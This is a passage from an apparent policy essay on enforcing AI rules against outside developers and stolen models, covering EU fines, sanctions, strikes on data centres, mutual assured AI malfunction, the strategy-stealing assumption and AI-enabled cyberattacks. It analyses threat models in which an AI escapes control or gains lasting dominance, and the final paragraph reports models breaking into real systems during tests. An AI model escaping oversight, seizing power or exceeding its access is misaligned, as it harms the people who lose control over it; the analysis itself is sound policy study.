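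Penalties can take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that Christoph treats as the closest precedent, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure for AI cases in which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, with a maximum of ten years. This would stop a developer from escaping a fine by dragging out the case, but it would not halt a system any sooner, and a training run can be over in days.

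The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the means to check claims about compute and test results, and to use every enforcement step against companies that do not comply, including removal from the market. Developers may doubt that a regulator will ever order a withdrawal if it has never done so.

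### Proving an imminent catastrophe

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which would set a much higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would make the decision.

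Independent evaluators would periodically examine each laboratory and its models. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The draft bill differs most from the EU's approach early in a project. The Commission can demand measures from a developer that has neglected its duties, even if no disaster is imminent. Under the draft bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent, but a half-trained model does not yet threaten anybody. The judge would also have to decide whether a 2 per cent chance of a million deaths counts as an imminent risk. A developer working in secret would not have hired a registered evaluator, and waiting for better evidence could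 be dangerous because a thief can copy a finished model within hours.

A high bar would make it harder for a government to block a model on a pretext, for example because its developer had criticised the president. Judges can also issue emergency orders within a day if the evidence is strong. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of the House of Representatives, and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

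### Two developers that denied the regulator's authority

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that police use to identify people. In 2022 the data-protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million for breaking European privacy law, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also ordered the company to stop collecting pictures of people in their countries, and several told it to delete those it already had.

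Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU, so EU law did not apply to it. When the company failed to show that it had obeyed the French order, the regulator ordered it to pay another €5.2 million. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, arguing that Clearview had ignored the earlier decisions. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, but it would not remove the photographs Clearview holds in America.

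Britain's regulator took more than three years to establish that it had any authority over Clearview. It fined the company £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the following year on the ground that Clearview served only foreign police forces and similar bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that British law did apply and sent the case back.

Clearview did make concessions in the United States, where it is based. In 2022 it settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the country. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the photographs a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $50 million. American courts could enforce their decisions because Clearview's assets and managers were in the United States.

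DeepSeek took a similar position in Italy. In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

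The order covered only DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially, so Italians could still run the model themselves or use it through another company. The order's scope was reasonable for a privacy regulator, since a copy on an Italian server sends nothing to China, but the same order would have achieved very little for a regulator worried about what the model could do.

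DeepSeek was later more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which had opened a separate case because the company did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The settlement did not change the order on personal data, but it shows that a developer that denies one authority has power over it may still negotiate with another when the demand is easy to meet.

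### When exclusion from a market gives leverage

OpenAI responded very differently when the same Italian data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023. The company blocked Italian users itself, then gave people more information about how it used their data, let them object to that use and added an age check. The service returned after about four weeks. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, and probably also wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere in Europe.

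Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €50 billion, a quarter of them in the EU, and keeps 40 per cent of its sales as profit. It expects to gain €4 billion by skipping a safety measure. The largest fine under the AI Act would be €1.5 billion, which would not deter it. A year's exclusion from the EU would cost it €5 billion in profit, which might. If only 2 per cent of its sales were in the EU, exclusion would cost it €400 million a year, and it could afford to leave.

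The threat of exclusion from a market gives a regulator leverage over a developer that earns a lot there, or expects to, as long as the developer would lose less by obeying than by leaving. The regulator also needs others, such as app stores, cloud companies and payment firms, to carry out the ban. European regulators had little leverage over Clearview because it had almost nothing to lose in Europe. The threat would also do little to stop a secret military project, which has no customers, or a criminal group, which would be unlikely to apply for permission to sell.

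Governments can also cut off a developer's supplies. A developer with no European customers may still need Dutch chip-making machines, foreign cloud services or a dollar bank account. This works better against states and secretive companies, but becomes less effective once they have enough chips of their own.

The developer's home government may retaliate. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the United States threatened tariffs that would cost Europe more than it thought the safety rule was worth, the Commission might hesitate to enforce the rule, even though it undoubtedly has the power to do so.

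### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2024 a group of Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2. They withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and they soon put copies back online. Microsoft could not take the model out of circulation, even though it knew exactly what it had released and acted almost at once.

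Downloaded model weights are harder to recall than a faulty car, which has a registered owner and needs a garage. Each copy is complete and works without an internet connection or any contact with its developer. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a court orders them all to delete it. If each independently obeys with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who kept a copy could publish it again. Inspectors could not confirm deletion either, since a holder could erase the file in front of them and keep another copy elsewhere.

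According to Soares, some US lawmakers want developers to build in a kill switch for suspending a model in an emergency. This would help with models that run on the developer's own servers. But anyone who holds a copy of a model controls the computer and the software around it, and could remove the switch or never install it.

Authorities can still limit where people find the model. A few websites host most open-weight models, and could take one down and block new uploads of it. They could automatically recognise exact copies by the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people routinely publish altered versions under new names. Removal would mainly stop casual users, because someone determined to misuse the model could get it through file-sharing networks or from a friend.

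Large-scale use and large-scale further training are easier to control because they still need many chips. If one copy of a model takes 16 H100s, a data centre with 10,000 could run 625 copies at once. Cloud companies could refuse to host a banned model, and inspectors at monitored data centres could check for it. These measures might prevent someone from running many AI agents for months, but they wouldn't prevent someone from asking one copy a few dangerous questions.

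Commercial use is even easier to limit. A bank or hospital will seldom build its services on an illegal model, because its auditors, insurers and customers could find out. Lawmakers could therefore keep a banned model out of most of the legitimate economy. That would reduce the ordinary harms that depend on how many people use a system, and take away the profit that might fund a better one. It would not stop criminals who already have the model from using it.

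### Sanctions between states

When the outside system belongs to a government, other governments can start with economic pressure. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the standard tools for enforcing MIRI's draft agreement. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring in other potential developers or suppress their projects. This is plausible for most countries, which need the United States or China for trade, chips or protection, but such pressure offers little help if the violator is one of those two.

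Sanctions have a modest record of success. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 cases and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34 per cent. That figure may be too high. An earlier edition had counted 40 successes among 115 cases, but Pape accepted only five of these in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). In most of the others, the target had yielded to force or had not really given way, or the outcome had no clear connection to the sanctions.

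These figures leave out governments that backed down before anyone imposed sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes have worked best on these governments. Since the late 1970s, countries that depend on the United States have known that they would lose American aid and trade if they started a weapons programme, and few have started one. Those that start anyway tend to have less to lose, so sanctions usually fail against them. For AI, this suggests announcing penalties early and making them automatic.

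Sanctions also work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to strict limits in July 2015. In the meantime, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. The sanctions helped produce an agreement, but a country that needed only two years to finish a decisive AI system would have had it long before then.

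### Sabotage and air strikes

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet in operation. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists, disputes the long-held view that the raid proved bombing works. Iraq never got a reactor that could make plutonium for a bomb, but Osirak was poorly suited to producing it, and inspectors and French technicians would have watched the reactor. Before the attack, Iraq's leaders had been interested in a bomb but had no consistent plan for building one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a large secret programme to enrich uranium.

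Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. He was an unreliable witness on other matters, but Braut-Hegghammer's account also describes a secret programme that became bigger and better organised, and inspectors largely missed it. The raid at least moved Iraq's effort from a site that foreigners could watch to several that they did not know about. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam might eventually have started the secret programme anyway, and would then have had a reactor as well, and nobody can rule that out.

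Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 had a better result. It destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built in the desert with North Korean help. Syria levelled the site and denied that it had held a reactor, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. The strike may not fully explain the outcome, because Syria also depended on foreign expertise it could not easily replace, and civil war broke out in 2011.

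Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Obama administration officials estimated that it had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, used nuclear inspectors' records to challenge that estimate. She found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks, and argued that discovering the worm taught Iran to protect itself better. Stuxnet killed nobody and started no war, a large advantage over bombs, but it escaped and infected computers around the world.

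In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. The strikes wrecked machines that international inspectors had been able to count. A leaked early American intelligence assessment suggested the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, though the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

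The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, in a much larger campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two governments evidently did not think the first strikes had ended the danger, though their aims now went well beyond nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states, and its drones damaged Amazon data centres in the region. Any verdict on how the 2026 war affected Iran's nuclear ambitions is provisional, since historians needed about thirty years to get a clear picture of what the Osirak raid had done.

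Of these attacks, only the one on Syria seems to have ended a programme. It hit a single reactor that the owner could not replace without foreign help. A large data centre full of imported chips may also be hard to replace without foreign suppliers, and the Amazon case shows that a country can damage one without bunker-busting bombs. But a strike gains little time unless the violator also loses its supply of chips, because it might otherwise rebuild within months.

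The most important part of an AI project, the model's weights, may survive an attack on its chips. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and an attack on day 60 destroys 8,000 of them. If the developer has saved the half-trained model elsewhere, the remaining 2,000 chips can finish in 200 days instead of 40, a delay of 160 days. If the attack also destroys every saved copy, they need 500 days and the delay is 460. Sabotage that secretly corrupts the saved copies might therefore delay the project longer than a bomb would. An attack after training has finished delays nothing if the weights are already stored elsewhere. The developer may also respond as Iraq did, by dividing its work among smaller sites that are harder to find.

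### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep great powers in check without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

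Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state were about to build an AI that gave it lasting dominance, or that might escape control, its rivals would have every reason to fear the project and stop it. They could begin with espionage and then secretly sabotage the project, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. A state that expects this, they argue, will not make a bid for dominance, because it would only waste its money. They believe that the major AI powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities and give each other more insight into their projects.

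MAIM is attractive as a means of enforcement because it applies even to states that have not signed a treaty or have violated one, and it does not require the strongest states to change their behaviour. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary for RAND, that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project whose danger is uncertain. They also doubted that an attacker could be confident of destroying enough of a rival's dispersed computing capacity, and saw a serious risk that strikes on a nuclear-armed country would escalate.

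Other critics focus on when a state should act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that a rival watching data centres could miss a breakthrough in training methods, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance and attack. Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft agreement, wrote in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear limit, set early enough to leave time for a response. "Superintelligence" is a poor limit because nobody can predict which training run will produce it.

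Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They proposed to draw the line at AI systems that carry out AI research with little or no human involvement, since this could suddenly speed up progress. They also thought the critics underestimated espionage. The largest data centres are hard to hide, AI companies have weak security, and a foreign service that reads the researchers' messages will learn of a breakthrough that would not show up in satellite images. They argued that deterrence does not need certainty, because a government may hold back if it thinks an attack is merely likely.

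The replies are strongest on whether states can observe AI projects, at least large ones in the United States and China today. They do less to settle how early a state must act. Companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and because that share increases gradually, a rival would have to choose the point at which it would fight and convince its opponent that it would.

The risk of war can make a threat to attack a rival's project hard to believe. Let *p* be the chance that the project would bring the rival decisive power, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack would start a major war. A state that considers a major war as bad as defeat by a superintelligence should attack only when *p* × *q* is greater than *w*. If, for illustration, *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent, it should attack only if the risk of war is below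 15 per cent. If it considers war three times as bad as defeat, the limit falls to 5 per cent. A government that doubts superintelligence is near will choose a much lower *p* and decide not to attack, and its rival may count on that.

The best argument for MAIM is that a threat that works never has to be carried out. But if states have to act on it repeatedly, the risk of war accumulates, just as the risk of a breach does. Three attacks that each have a 10 per cent risk of starting a war have a combined risk of 27 per cent. Covert sabotage would probably be less risky than bombing, but the target might not realise that anyone was trying to deter it.

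An agreement with inspections could lower these risks, because a state that can check a suspicious data centre has less reason to bomb it on a guess. Neither MAIM nor an agreement would do much about a group that already has a copy of a capable model and a few dozen chips. A government could arrest the group's members if they lived in a country willing to cooperate, but it could not credibly threaten to bomb every building where they might be.

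## What one outside system can do to everyone else

A group with a stolen model and a few dozen chips might escape every kind of enforcement described so far. How much that matters depends on *h*, the chance that a finished system does decisive harm or brings down the regulatory regime.

An outside system might only add to existing harm, for example by helping criminals break into more companies. It might cause a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic, from which the world eventually recovers. Or it might give its owner, or the system itself, lasting dominance over everyone else.

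A regime that stops most outside systems can prevent most of the harm they would add. A single system can still cause a catastrophe, but how other people respond affects how bad it gets. Lasting dominance would leave nobody able to respond, and that possibility is the main argument for perfect enforcement. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They want a halt mainly because they fear an AI system could permanently take power from people.

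### How one project could outgrow all the others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought an AI project might gain one through rapid self-improvement. In his account, the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the system does most of the research itself, each improvement also increases the effort available for the next. If the system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably finish before anyone else got started, whereas several projects would probably stay close together if it took decades.

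Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is 2.8 times as capable as the follower 21 months after its start, and almost nine times as capable after 23 months and a week. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader's capability has doubled several times in those six months.

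Nobody knows whether AI research will speed up in this way. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates of when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033, and think the resulting feedback loop might produce a system far beyond human ability within months or a few years. But improvements might become harder to find, or depend on experiments that need many chips. A shortage of chips would hold back a small outside project more than a large laboratory, so an outsider would be unlikely to win this race unless the laboratories had stopped competing.

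A technological lead does not always bring dominance, either. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. It had fewer than 200 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and another war would have been enormously costly and unpopular. Bostrom acknowledged that caution, doubt and internal disagreement can keep a government from using such an advantage, but he thought they would restrain a superintelligence less.

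The outsider's intentions may not matter if it cannot control what it builds. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled economic, military or technological power if it obeyed its developer, and might disempower the developer along with everyone else if it did not. They believe no known method could make a superintelligence safe, so the outcome would be disastrous even if a well-meaning company built it.

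They also argue that an outside system could do terrible damage without dominating anyone. Some technologies may be offence-dominant, meaning attack is cheaper or faster than defence. They give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may strike before defences are ready. For example, an AI system might learn to break into power stations before anyone has used AI to secure them. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too difficult to defend against.

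The argument is strong if superintelligence produces many new technologies. If there were 20, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being that dangerous, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was. But most of today's outside systems are far from superintelligent. Scher and colleagues also offer the claim as a judgement and don't estimate how often such technologies arise.

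### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined a reason to expect a small rival to stay small. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it and win. Christiano's assumption is that a group of people could match anything an AI with similar resources and hostile or alien goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future.

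Suppose such an AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people control the other 99 per cent with AI systems that work for them. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the rival AI, and copy its strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the rival, which would leave the rival with about 1 per cent. The people could do better by joining forces against it.

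To overtake everyone else, the rival would have to grow faster for a long time. If its resources grew by 20 per cent a year and everyone else's by 10 per cent, it would need 53 years to go from 1 per cent of the total to half, but less than eight years if its own resources doubled every year. The assumption requires others to be able to copy whatever makes the rival grow, so it conflicts directly with rapid self-improvement.

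Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI that is both safe and as capable as the rival's. People are also physically fragile. An AI that did not need clean air or food could threaten to kill everyone, and people could not make an equivalent threat. It might also care more about the distant future than people do, and save and invest while they spend. In the discussion below the post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

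The researcher Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that people may fail to understand a subtle strategy and so be unable to copy it. He also said the assumption is better seen as a goal. If that goal is too hard to reach, he wrote, people would do better to work on something else, such as getting governments to prevent dangerous AI from arising.

Halting AI development means deliberately giving up strategy-stealing, because an outsider's best strategy would be to train a better model, and everyone else has promised not to do that. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore much more reassuring under rules that let supervised laboratories continue than under a ban like MIRI's.

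### When more investment helps the defender

Cheap AI makes both attackers and defenders more productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders later.

In one model of zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. On average, the attacker is left with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly all the flaws it finds. With enough effort, the defender finds and repairs almost all the flaws.

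The result is different if the number of possible attacks is unlimited. In a model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, every interceptor has some chance of missing, so more missiles get through as both sides build more. The table is based on 100 software flaws and one interceptor per missile, with each interceptor having an 80 per cent chance of hitting.

| Flaws found, or missiles and interceptors fired, by each side | Flaws the attacker can still use | Missiles that get through |
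|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 21 | 6 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 70 | 21 | 14 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern in the middle column. A fully defended point must be safe from attack. The defender must be able to cover every point if it invests enough. At lower levels of investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. And the attack must succeed if it gets through at any point and fail otherwise. The second condition probably fails for missile defence, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

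Software may meet all four conditions, but the model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find and that programmers add no new flaws. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them, the defender benefits, because the attacker has fewer flaws that the defender hasn't also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research. The second condition looks doubtful there too, because nobody can quickly make everyone immune to a new disease.

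In the model, a small attacker can also achieve little against a thorough defender. If the defender repairs 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker can find only five, an average of 0.5 of those five will be unrepaired. An attacker that needs only one flaw would still have about a 40 per cent chance of success.

### Resilience and the adaptation buffer

If defenders can eventually win, governments could spend less effort on keeping capable models out of the wrong hands and more on making attacks fail. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They object that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, known as non-proliferation, depends on a single chokepoint.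 A discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the response to earlier hacking tools. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have long worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. But defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which work whether or not an attacker had help from AI.

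They acknowledge that the earlier transition was not painless, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act together, which the US government does badly, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president. But resilience does not need everyone to take part. A hospital that repairs its computers protects its patients even if the one next door does nothing. The exception is a service that many others rely on, such as a power grid.

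In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argued that controlling which AI systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They proposed adding measures that help society avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and repair the damage, none of which depends on finding the developer.

Such measures take time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for them the "adaptation buffer". It begins when frontier models demonstrate a dangerous ability, or when people can clearly see it coming, and ends when models with that ability are widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

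Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced model at any moment takes a huge cluster to train, so governments can realistically limit who builds one. But a terrorist who wants to damage a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, and training such a model takes less compute each year. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

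Regulation that eventually fails to contain a dangerous model can still give defenders more time. If they repair 15 per cent of the remaining weaknesses each month, 61 per cent are left after three months and 14 per cent after a year. A rule that delays the model's spread from three months to a year would therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if everyone gets the model in the end. If defenders do nothing in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm.

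Toner thinks limited restrictions on access can be worthwhile for this reason, and that better forecasts would help people start the work earlier. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. She excludes from her argument the danger of AI systems taking control themselves, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than they are. Her argument therefore applies to added harm and to some catastrophes, but not to lasting dominance.

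### Claude Mythos as a test of the buffer

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a small group of partners. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company restricted the model because it was so good at finding flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

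The programme for the partners, Project Glasswing, was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

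Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 high-severity or critical flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 per cent were real, though only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The figure was bound to rise, since many of the reports were recent and the industry's usual deadline is 90 days. Companies repairing their own code were faster, using another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

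These delays weaken the reassuring half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. Suppose a defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and an attacker finds 50. The attacker is left with five usable flaws if the defender has repaired all 90, but about 44 if the defender has repaired only 14 per cent of them. A published repair can even help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw is before everyone has installed the new version. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the programme's support, from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repairs installed.

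In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. Anthropic separately released a version without some of these safeguards as a new Mythos model.

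Restricted access lasted nine weeks, less than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to repair a single flaw. The safeguards could give maintainers more time for as long as they worked, but they covered only Anthropic's own model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. If the nearest rival needed seven months from the April announcement, it would have caught up around November. An outsider who trained or stole a similar model would have no reason to add safeguards.

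Project Glasswing supports Toner's argument that a buffer can be useful, since defenders found and fixed many flaws they would otherwise have missed. It also shows that the buffer can end before ordinary repairs are finished. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have few people who could do this work.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

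*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 22 September 2026) reported that software makers had issued repairs at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. It described a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers would gain more from AI than defenders for now. An attacker's AI can easily check whether a break-in has worked, and little is lost if it fails. A defender's AI has no such clear signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step.

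Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks took systems down and others gave attackers a foothold in a network.

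The British reports are good evidence that cheap, widely available AI adds to existing harm. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The attackers were faster and more persistent than before, but also noisy and so easy to detect. The open models in this case were outside systems, and they caused widespread damage without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

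The reports are much less informative about the most capable systems, because the attackers mostly didn't have them. The NCSC also learns more about conspicuous attacks than about stealthy ones, so a more skilful attacker might not appear in its figures. The lack of a catastrophe between September and November isn't very informative either. Even if the chance of one had been 63 per cent each month, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of none in all three months.

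Newer evidence suggests that stronger systems will be much more dangerous. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this a significant step up and advised organisations to expose fewer of their systems to the internet. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had already forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

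### When lawful systems could contain an outside one

Lawful AI systems can help protect society from an outside one if their lead over it is longer than the time defenders need to use it. If defenders take one month to find and check a set of flaws, two weeks to write the repairs and three months to get most people to install them, they need a lead of more than four and a half months. Installing repairs faster would therefore be as useful as having a longer lead.

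Defenders also benefit from being able to run more copies of a model. A group with 16 H100 chips can run about one copy of a very large model, while a cloud company with 160,000 can run 10,000. The extra copies help a lot when the work can be divided, as in a search through millions of lines of code, but they help less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten defenders has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one finds it. If they all use the same model and overlook the same things, that chance may be close to 30 per cent.

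The lawful systems must also be safe, or they add to the danger they are meant to reduce. The EU's AI Office has been examining break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Martin reported in September that models from Google and Meta also got into real computer systems during security tests in summer 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

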